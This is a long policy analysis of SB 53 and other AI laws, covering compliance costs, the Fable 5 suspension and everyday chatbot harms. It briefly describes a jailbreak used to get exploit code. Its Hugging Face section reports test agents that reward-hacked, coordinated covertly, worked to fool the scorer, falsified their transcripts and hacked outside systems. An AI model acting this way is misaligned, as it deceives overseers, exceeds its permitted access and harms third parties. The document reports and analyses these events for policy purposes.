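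Legislators could reduce this risk at fairly little expense by requiring developers to publish how many dangerous test requests get through and how many legitimate ones the system refuses. SecureBio already publishes both rates together for the models it tests. A regulator that saw only the first rate would have every reason to ask for stricter filters, and could miss the point at which they hindered research more than their protection justified. The test requests would have to include real dual-use research, as BioSecBench-Refusal's do, because otherwise a company could turn away most virologists and still report almost no over-refusal.

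## What the laws cost developers and users

Filters that turn scientists away are an indirect cost, since no statute demands them. Critics of the catastrophic-risk laws also describe four more direct costs, and each would show up in different evidence:

- Companies spend staff time and legal fees on compliance. The evidence would be their budgets, minus what they already spent on voluntary safety policies.
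- Releases may come later. A clear case would be a finished model that waited for a document or an official. Failing that, one could check whether the gap between training and release grew among developers the law covers but not among others.
- Developers may hold back research or open models because they fear liability. The best evidence would be a company that had planned to publish and could show that the law changed its mind.
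- States may set conflicting rules. Proof would be two duties that no single practice can satisfy, or staff doing the same work twice in different formats.

Very little evidence of this kind is public, and most of the figures that critics quote measure something else.

### What the usual figures measure

Joshua Levine's Cato paper on the opportunity cost of state AI laws gives no figure for compliance spending and no model from which a reader could calculate it. Levine instead compares the American and European economies, noting that the seven largest American technology firms are worth 20 times as much as the EU's seven largest, and that American start-ups attracted 165% more venture capital than European ones in 2023. The EU's AI Act can't have caused that venture-capital gap, because it became law only in 2024.

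Levine also quotes forecasts, from Goldman Sachs and others, that AI could raise global GDP by 2–10% within a few years. These forecasts are for AI as a whole, so they would equal the cost of a law only if the law stopped all of the gain. They do support his case in a more modest way, because even a small loss could be expensive. If AI raised world output by 7%, a law that prevented one thousandth of that gain would cost roughly $8 billion a year. That would be a high cost for a few published documents, but someone would first have to show that the law causes a loss that large.

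Most of Levine's examples are laws that don't focus on catastrophic risk. He names Colorado and Utah as the first states to regulate models, but Utah's act mainly explains how existing law applies to AI and lets companies seek relief from regulation. He mentions SB 1047 once, as a bill that many in the technology industry opposed, and his paper came out more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The closest he comes to measuring costs is citing a working paper on Europe's privacy law, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, in his notes. That law applies to even the smallest app maker that handles personal data, whereas SB 53's heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue.

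States pass far more rules on privacy and automated decisions than on frontier models. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that California legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on 31 August 2026 alone. One of them, SB 947, stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. The state's Chamber of Commerce warned that the bill's broad definitions would create compliance problems, and those problems could affect employers of every kind. Laws like this would probably account for most of the cost in any total for "state AI laws", and repealing SB 53 would hardly change that total.

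Official documents don't provide the missing cost figures. In September 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection marked SB 53 as a bill with fiscal effects, but its analysis included no dollar estimate. California's fiscal reviews cover a bill's cost to the state budget, so even an estimate would have revealed little about costs to companies. The state has to receive and review incident reports, advise the legislature on definitions every year and plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster. Building the cluster would probably cost far more than everything else in the act, but its purpose is to help researchers, and the legislature would have to fund it separately.

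Estimates for Europe would tend to overstate the cost of the American laws, because the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any state law, according to CSIS. The European Commission's own cost estimates, published with the first draft of the AI Act in 2021, also leave out the duties on general-purpose models, which legislators added later. Levine says the Act is already dissuading leading developers from launching models in Europe. That kind of evidence is relevant, but the article he cites dates from November 2024, nine months before the general-purpose duties took effect. Any delays by then were a response to rules that companies expected or to other laws.

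### The compliance work itself

Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises companies' chief lawyers to prepare for SB 53 by settling what it means to "discover" an incident, since they have 15 days from discovery to report it. They also have to decide which uses count as deploying a model, notify the employees whom the whistleblower rules protect, and schedule the regular filings on internal use. A company may redact trade secrets and security details from its published documents, but according to the committee's analysis, it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

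Suppose, hypothetically, that complying with the law takes 20 people who cost $500,000 each. The total of $10 million would be 2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and 0.02% for a company with revenue of $50 billion. The leading developers would have spent part of that money without the law, because they already had voluntary safety policies.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations thought a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, wanted at least 60 days to correct mistakes, and called quarterly summaries unnecessary. These complaints about drafting are reasonable, and legislators could have addressed most of them with little loss of safety. The groups also quoted a warning from Newsom's working group that thresholds based on a company's size could cover big firms in other industries that are only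 exploring AI. That is unlikely under the final text, because such a firm would be covered only if it also trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Some free-market scholars find this burden acceptable. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Will Rinehart, also at AEI, attacked New York's original bill.

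### SB 53's first year

Anyone can read the safety frameworks and transparency reports that developers have published since January 2026, but the statute exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from public-records requests. Early in 2026, the Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, had not released its official reporting system and was giving out contact details instead. Its first anonymised summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell how much developers have had to report.

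The number is probably small, because most kinds of critical safety incident require that somebody was hurt. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, worry about too little information reaching the state, not too much. They also describe basic questions that California must settle at the start, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The answers could make the law more expensive. (One of the report's writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the working group behind SB 53 and has since joined Anthropic, so it is a friendly assessment.)

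Fines would be a poor measure of the burden, because a year without penalties could mean either that companies complied easily or that nobody checked. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised the lack of systematic checks. The costs may also rise, since Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing in September 2026. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits and AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors. Neither bill affected SB 53's first nine months.

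Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks on 18 November 2026, as Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. This shows that fast releases are possible under a disclosure law, but the law may still have slowed them. Without it, Google might have released a fifth model, or the same four a few days sooner. AI was also speeding up AI development that year, which could easily have hidden a small delay.

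The usual way to deal with this problem is to compare companies that a law covers with similar ones that it doesn't. Few such comparisons are possible here, because California's SB 53 covers all the leading American developers, and Chinese developers differ in too many other ways, including their access to chips. A slowdown would have been just as hard to interpret, because someone who saw only the dates might have blamed SB 53 for delays that had other causes. Anthropic postponed training its next model until January for reasons of its own, and OpenAI held back the public launch of GPT-5.6 in June because the federal government asked it to, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

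The fear for open models was mostly about SB 1047's penalties for damage, which SB 53 dropped. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies still wanted SB 53 to state that a developer is not responsible for models that unaffiliated people have substantially modified, and warned that the law would otherwise chill innovation. An open-model developer could reasonably want the same assurance, because it can't control what happens to a model after people download it.

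Ordinary negligence law probably worries such a developer more, because damages, unlike SB 53's fines, are not capped at $1 million. SB 53 might add to that worry, since a victim's lawyer could cite a company's departure from its published framework as evidence of carelessness. This might lead a company to promise less or keep a model closed. But there is no record of why a company keeps a model closed, and companies also have commercial reasons to prefer selling access.

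Legislators can learn little from any of this about a law that can stop a model. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) describes SB 53 as requiring only "disclosure of intentions". A disclosure law costs roughly the same amount every year, whereas a power to suspend models may cost almost nothing for years and then a great deal in a month. If officials used that power once in five years, the low costs in the other four would make it look harmless.

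### Conflicts between states

The state frontier laws differ, but in most cases a company can satisfy all of them by meeting the strictest requirement. CSIS compared nine texts, including six state bills, the EU's code of practice and companies' voluntary commitments made in Seoul in 2024. A developer that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours will also meet California's usual 15-day deadline. One that hires an outside evaluator to comply with Illinois law breaks no rule in California or New York, where outside evaluation is optional. No state has revived SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, which CSIS calls one of that bill's most controversial provisions.

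Three states may still require three different forms, and the strictest state in effect sets the rule for the whole country without having to win support elsewhere. Similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts could add two more sets of filings, and courts may interpret the same wording differently. But if a company has to file five versions of one report, a shared form could largely solve the duplication. SB 53 already provides part of this solution by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule instead.

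### The June 2026 export order

The best example of what developers and users lose when a model is stopped comes from outside these laws. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that Trump had dropped a planned 90-day window after the industry complained, and that the order ruled out compulsory licensing.

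Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent a letter ordering it to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

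The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards, and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays David Sacks's account of the government's side. In that account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, the company refused, and export controls were the last resort against something that could help make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), called the jailbreak narrow and said the letter gave no details of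 the security concern. It added that new releases would essentially stop across the industry if the government treated every developer this way.

Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. If they were right, the order did very little to improve security.

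The government let some American organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a 19-day absence. Sobhan reports that, in return, Anthropic promised Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that it would look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls.

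Most users probably lost little. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and nobody could have come to depend heavily on a three-day-old model. If Fable 5 saved someone one more hour a week than the next best model, they lost a little under three hours during the 19 days without it. The same order would have done much more damage a year after release.

Businesses had extra work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised clients to find every internal tool that might call the two models, including those that automatically switch to the newest model. It also advised them to check which foreign nationals had access, and to review their promises to customers before moving work to another model.

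The order also hindered programmers after it ended. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company's new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Some European lawmakers took the episode as proof that the EU needs its own AI. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) reported that Anthropic, recently valued at $965 billion, had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and that investors might now doubt whether the government would let it compete.

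### Whether a statute would have helped

R Street argues that the affair shows what happens when government can switch off a model. It calls the order arbitrary because other models vulnerable to the same technique faced no controls. It also suspects a political motive, since the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic over a contract dispute. Now that the government has used export controls this way, R Street argues, any administration can do it again to a company it finds inconvenient. Like Castro, R Street also worries that developers will lose foreign customers.

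The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026) accepts most of these facts but blames the lack of a clear public process. Officials had no law written for the purpose, so they used export controls, which were designed for other things. Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The legal basis was shaky because, as Rozenshtein points out, export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that stays on American servers. The House had passed a bill in January to extend the law to such remote access.

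The Atlantic Council wants Congress to require published criteria and a written finding before the government can suspend a model. Its proposal differs from both the June order and the FRONTIER Act:

| | June 2026 order | Atlantic Council's proposal | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | National security, without details | Written finding of broad, ongoing harm | Finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
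| Who decides | Commerce | Commerce, but only on a written finding by its AI testing centre | Commerce |
| Time limit | None stated; lasted 19 days | 30 days, renewable with new evidence | 45 days, or 90 for a final order, renewable with a new finding |

The June order was costly and badly handled on both readings. They differ on what would happen if officials had a clear legal power to suspend models, and a single case can't settle that. The Atlantic Council expects fewer abrupt decisions, because a company could see the criteria in advance and appeal. A sceptic can answer that officials would use a clear power more often than a doubtful one.

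If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is right, the June order would probably have failed the FRONTIER Act's test, because a technique that also worked on eight other models is unlikely to have created an imminent catastrophe. If Sacks's account is right, the order might have passed, and an initial order under the Act could have lasted more than twice as long as the June order did. A new statute would also have to limit the government's existing power under export law. Otherwise, an administration that could not show an imminent catastrophe could use that power to issue another order by letter.

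## Whether safeguards against catastrophe also reduce everyday harms

Supporters of catastrophic-risk laws say that safeguards against disaster also protect people from everyday harm. For example, a company whose engineers can safely report a skipped test should release fewer dangerous chatbots. If that is right, legislators have less need to choose between preventing disasters and reducing everyday harm. The claim is weak as a description of what SB 53 covers. It is stronger for some of the engineering that keeps models under control, but the law leaves most of that engineering to developers.

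### Four cases under SB 53

SB 53 could help by requiring the developer's safety framework to address the danger, requiring a report to the state, or protecting an employee who gives a warning. The table shows which of these would likely apply in four cases, based on AGORA's copy of the statute.

| Case | Safety framework | Incident report | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager harmed by a chatbot | No | Very unlikely | No |
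| Sexual deepfake | No | No | No |
| AI-assisted fraud | Only for thefts above $1 billion that a model commits largely on its own | Only after such a theft | Only for warnings about such a theft |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Yes | Disputed; the state says no | Probably, for some staff |

Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, and the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports their allegation that the chatbot gave him information about suicide methods. He died before SB 53 took effect, but the same facts today would fall almost entirely outside the law. A safety framework under SB 53 deals with incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Even if a chatbot contributed to 51 deaths in 51 separate conversations, they would probably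 not count as a single incident.

The reporting duty comes closer to covering everyday harms, because it applies to "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", and one death is enough. The statute does not define loss of control, so a lawyer could argue that a developer has lost control of a model that ignores the developer's rules about suicide. But most people would take the phrase to mean a model that escapes or defies its operator, not a chatbot that answers a user.

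SB 53 also would not protect an employee on a child-safety team who warned about suicidal users. It protects only people who work on critical safety incidents, and only when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the statute. The child-safety employee would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact. That law protects reports of suspected lawbreaking.

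Suppose a student uses an AI model to make a fake nude image of a classmate. None of the three protections applies, because nobody dies, the damage is far below $1 billion, and a person directs the model throughout. A fake video of a chief executive could cut a company's market value by $5 billion and still fall outside SB 53, which doesn't count losses in share value. California has separate laws on deepfakes and fraud, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

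The definition of catastrophic risk includes "theft by false pretense" (getting property by lying), but only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and the loss exceeds $1 billion. A gang that clones voices to trick pensioners meets neither condition. A developer that takes this clause seriously might still test whether its agents can commit fraud unaided, and the results could help it prevent smaller frauds. But each developer sets its own thresholds and could look only for enormous thefts.

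### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, is the hardest of the four cases. The best independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

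On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began a round of tests to measure how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, and each had to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure their full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

Some of the tasks were impossible, which the test's designers had not intended. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave one another messages in a shared system for installing software. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

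The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed that the automated scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated, so hundreds of them worked together on ways to fool it. Some took risks with their own scores to gather information for the group. By 11 July about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they did this mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Some recognised that the attack went beyond their assignment and carried on anyway.

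The effort did not serve even the agents' own goal, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were guarding against. But they took over servers at Hugging Face and obtained some private data and credentials. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. Agents had also broken into OpenAI's own research systems before its monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

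METR's account has important limits. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR relied on AI agents, which it called "often-unreliable", to read most of the material. The agreed scope excluded how OpenAI handled earlier warnings. OpenAI reported that in late May one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but that the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not understand what this meant.

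SB 53 requires a framework for this sort of danger, including the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. The statute might also have protected a member of the team that noticed the activity in May, if that person worked on critical safety incidents and had good reason to believe a catastrophic risk posed a substantial danger to the public.

It is less clear whether the attack had to be reported. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on models that deceive their developer could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubted that the attack met all of that clause's conditions. They wrote in July, when it was not yet public whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

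METR's findings, published on 26 August, strengthen the case for a report. Agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful, small-scale falsification. The law's exclusion covers tests designed to provoke deception, whereas OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads too much into the exclusion when it states that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. It remains unclear whether the attack showed materially increased catastrophic risk, as the clause requires. Hundreds of agents attacking a company without human direction seems good evidence that it did, but a court might want a closer connection to mass injury or enormous damage.

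California's officials took the narrower view. Mission Local (2026) reports that Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. This was 16 days before METR published its evidence of falsified transcripts. The public learned the details only because OpenAI chose to publish them and give investigators access.

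### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on much older and more general law when he sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. He also claims that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people.

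*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he argues, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure covers losses of control reported by the company, not confirmed cyberattacks.

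OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The objection has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that agents had broken out of their tests. But if other labs share the problem, that is a reason to widen enforcement, and it does not make OpenAI's tests any safer.

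The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court found one violation by each of the two named companies in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single breach, though a court could count violations very differently. The state's more important request is for an order that would make OpenAI change its practices. No court has yet ruled on any of this.

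### How safeguards might help other people

The attack on Hugging Face was an everyday harm, because the damage was far below the catastrophic threshold. It is therefore the best evidence that security against intrusion and escape also protects ordinary people. The better containment that a developer needs to prevent a catastrophic escape would also have protected Hugging Face and its users. OpenAI responded by building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and tightening control of model weights. In a September statement quoted in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), Wiener, Bores and the Illinois legislator Daniel Didech linked the attack to the safety of digital infrastructure in general.

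SB 53 is only partly responsible for any such benefit. It requires large developers to describe their containment, but OpenAI tightened its containment after a public embarrassment. Protecting weights from theft is likely to help less than containment does. A thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards and sell it to scammers, but scammers can already download capable open-weight models.

Testing can both prevent and cause everyday harm. A developer that tests for deception may discover that its model also misleads ordinary customers. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a safety test, and OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible. A law that encourages more tests of dangerous abilities without requiring secure conditions could therefore cause the kind of harm its supporters hope to reduce.

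OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That rule would protect ordinary companies from damage far smaller than $1 billion.

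Monitoring how people use a model could provide both kinds of protection, because a system that detects someone planning an attack could also detect someone in despair, but recent lawsuits suggest that detection is often not the main obstacle. The parents of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese boy of 15, allege that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that it alerted neither them nor the authorities. They also claim that OpenAI had the technical means to flag dangerous conversations or restrict users, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). The Canadian province of British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the killer's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*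 (2026).

In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. SB 53 does not settle whether companies have such a duty, since it neither requires developers to monitor users nor specifies how to respond to a suicidal user. A drawback of a duty to report is that companies would have to pass on more private conversations, including many false alarms. Monitoring for catastrophic misuse may give a company tools that could also reduce everyday harms, but there is no good evidence yet that it leads the company to use them that way.

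Whistleblowers have already helped in cases about everyday harm. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly over harm from ChatGPT. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states rely partly on whistleblowers and other internal watchdogs, who indicated that the company should have known about the dangers and was rushing out models with too little testing. This is good evidence for the value of whistleblowers, but not for SB 53's particular protections. Those protections could help indirectly, because an employee may report any breach of the company's safety framework. Managers who cut short a promised test for weapons risks may be cutting other tests too, and investigating one could expose the others.

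Incident reporting has the least evidence behind it. In principle it could work well, because if one developer's agents found a way out of a test, the state could warn other developers and the companies whose systems were at risk. But the duty to report produced no report in its first prominent case, and a coalition of attorneys general had to demand information from OpenAI instead, as Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) describes. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

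Part of the problem is that legislators in 2025 limited several categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", in the words of the California State Assembly's analysis. This spares companies paperwork, but the state often learns of a danger only after someone has been harmed. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of whatever is most likely to change people's understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected ability or a security failure. They would keep the reporting burden light and allow more time for less urgent reports.

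California may soon widen the reporting duty. In September Newsom asked state agencies how to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations he released on 18 November would shorten the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and let the state order an emergency shutdown, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports. By late November his administration had drafted a bill that he wanted legislators to pass within 30 days, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Reports of escaped agents would help companies like Hugging Face but do little for a teenager who grows attached to a chatbot that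 is still under its developer's control.

### Methods that make models behave better

The overlap is probably greater in research on why models do things that nobody intended. OpenAI named reward hacking as one of the main causes of the July attack. In reward hacking, a model finds an unintended way to get a high score instead of doing the task. Ordinary users encounter the same problem on a smaller scale. Arnold and Llerena describe a case found by METR in which a model was supposed to update a web app but instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. Customers who pay for working software would benefit from a model that doesn't do this.

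Sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, can do more serious damage. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT drew up a plan for her to stop taking her medication, urged her to hide it from her doctors and praised her for refusing a blood test. She died in February 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that her conversations were with GPT-4o, which critics had called too agreeable and which OpenAI withdrew from its consumer app the day after her death. The allegations are unproven, but they show why a method that made models less sycophantic could matter in everyday use, apart from any effect on catastrophic risk.

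OpenAI says it has invested heavily in finding and patching reward hacks, and it stepped up its alignment training after the July attack. This work could also protect ordinary users, because a model that learns not to cheat its testers might be less likely to mislead a customer.

That is plausible but unproven. A chatbot could score better on a sycophancy test and still give a sick person dangerous advice after weeks of conversation. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep a product agreeable if that brings users back more often. The eight states accuse OpenAI of something similar, citing sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as signs that it was trying to make users dependent.

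### What these safeguards miss

Filters for hazardous knowledge do not prevent many everyday harms, because those harms don't involve the content the filters detect. For example, a lonely boy can become more dependent on a chatbot over several months without ever discussing weapons, and each message may look harmless.

Bias is hard to see in a single decision. If a model rates one job applicant 6 out of 10, nobody can tell from that rating whether it is unfair. To find the bias, someone has to compare the ratings of many applicants from different groups. Research on deception doesn't solve this problem, since a model that doesn't deceive its developer could still be biased.

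A narrow legal definition of catastrophic risk might draw safety staff away from everyday harms. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking a promise about catastrophic risk, but not for ignoring emotional dependence. A manager might therefore assign more safety engineers to catastrophic risk.

The Wan case offers some indirect support for this worry. Her family's lawyers point to OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for model behavior. The Spec made refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a rule that users could not override, but gave less authority to its guidance against regulated medical advice. The lawyers argue that OpenAI knew how to build the stronger limit and did not use it for medicine. If they are right, a plausible explanation is that companies set their firmest limits where they expect the most legal trouble. But nobody has shown that SB 53 caused a company to move staff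 away from everyday harms, and new laws on those harms would give companies a reason to work on them.

### Tools aimed at everyday harms

California now has a law that was written for cases like Raine's. Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, with OpenAI's public support, and legislators named it Adam's Law after him. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) sets out its main duties for companies that let children use companion chatbots:

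- They must assess the risks to children before offering a new or substantially modified chatbot, and document measures that reasonably reduce them.
- They need a crisis protocol, which includes referrals to crisis services and action in response to a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm.
- By default, a child may use the chatbot for no more than one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. Notifications are off and so, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and over, is long-term memory. Only a parent can change these settings.

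Nothing in SB 53 is as specific as this. Adam's Law also applies to anyone who offers the chatbot, regardless of how much computation was used to train the model, so it covers small companies that SB 53 leaves out. It may still fail, since children can lie about their age and a two-hour limit will not stop every harmful conversation. But legislators could check how often crisis protocols operate and whether children get around the limits. Once the duties in Adam's Law take effect, an employee who reports a breach should be able to use the general whistleblower law, which would fill part of the gap SB 53 leaves.

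Lawsuits can address harms that legislators didn't foresee. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries that a defective product causes, with no minimum number of victims. Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, combines strict liability with negligence, deceptive practices and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Many private cases about ChatGPT are proceeding together in California's courts. But lawsuits start after the injury, and a family has to prove that the chatbot helped to cause it, which will often be difficult after a suicide.

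Disclosure could make such cases easier to win. The Wans' lawyers could compare ChatGPT's conduct with OpenAI's rules because OpenAI had published them. Lawyers might use the transparency reports that SB 53 requires in the same way. If a company states in a report that its model is not for medical advice and then promotes it to patients, a plaintiff's lawyer could use the report as evidence. This is probably the most realistic way for SB 53 to help victims of everyday harms, though none of these cases is yet known to have depended on such a report. The statute also preserves people's rights under other laws, so a company can't use compliance as a general defense against lawsuits.

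The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices, even when no catastrophe is involved. A company that falsely tells parents its chatbot is safe may be acting deceptively, however few people the chatbot hurts.

California's lawsuit uses a similar state law to challenge how OpenAI handles dangerous models. The eight states also raise both concerns, citing the Hugging Face attack alongside harm to children, and Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. So far, laws written for everyday harms have done more to bring dangerous testing before the courts than SB 53 has done to help people hurt by chatbots.

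## How to weigh likely gains against unlikely disasters

Legislators can rarely tell afterwards whether a catastrophic-risk law has worked, so they have to decide in advance by comparing fairly likely gains with unlikely but enormous losses. Nobody knows even roughly how likely an AI disaster is, so legislators can't reliably use the obvious method of multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability.

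### What is known about the probability

The best recent evidence is about cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in the title took over the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

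GPT-6.2 Astra scored 12 out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra scored 11 out of 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A typical success took GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Given only a goal, the models devised their own experiments and built tools to reach it.

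The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. These conditions helped the models, but real attackers could use better software or a bigger budget, or guide the model themselves. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

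Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports less dramatic results from tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the "Elite" category.

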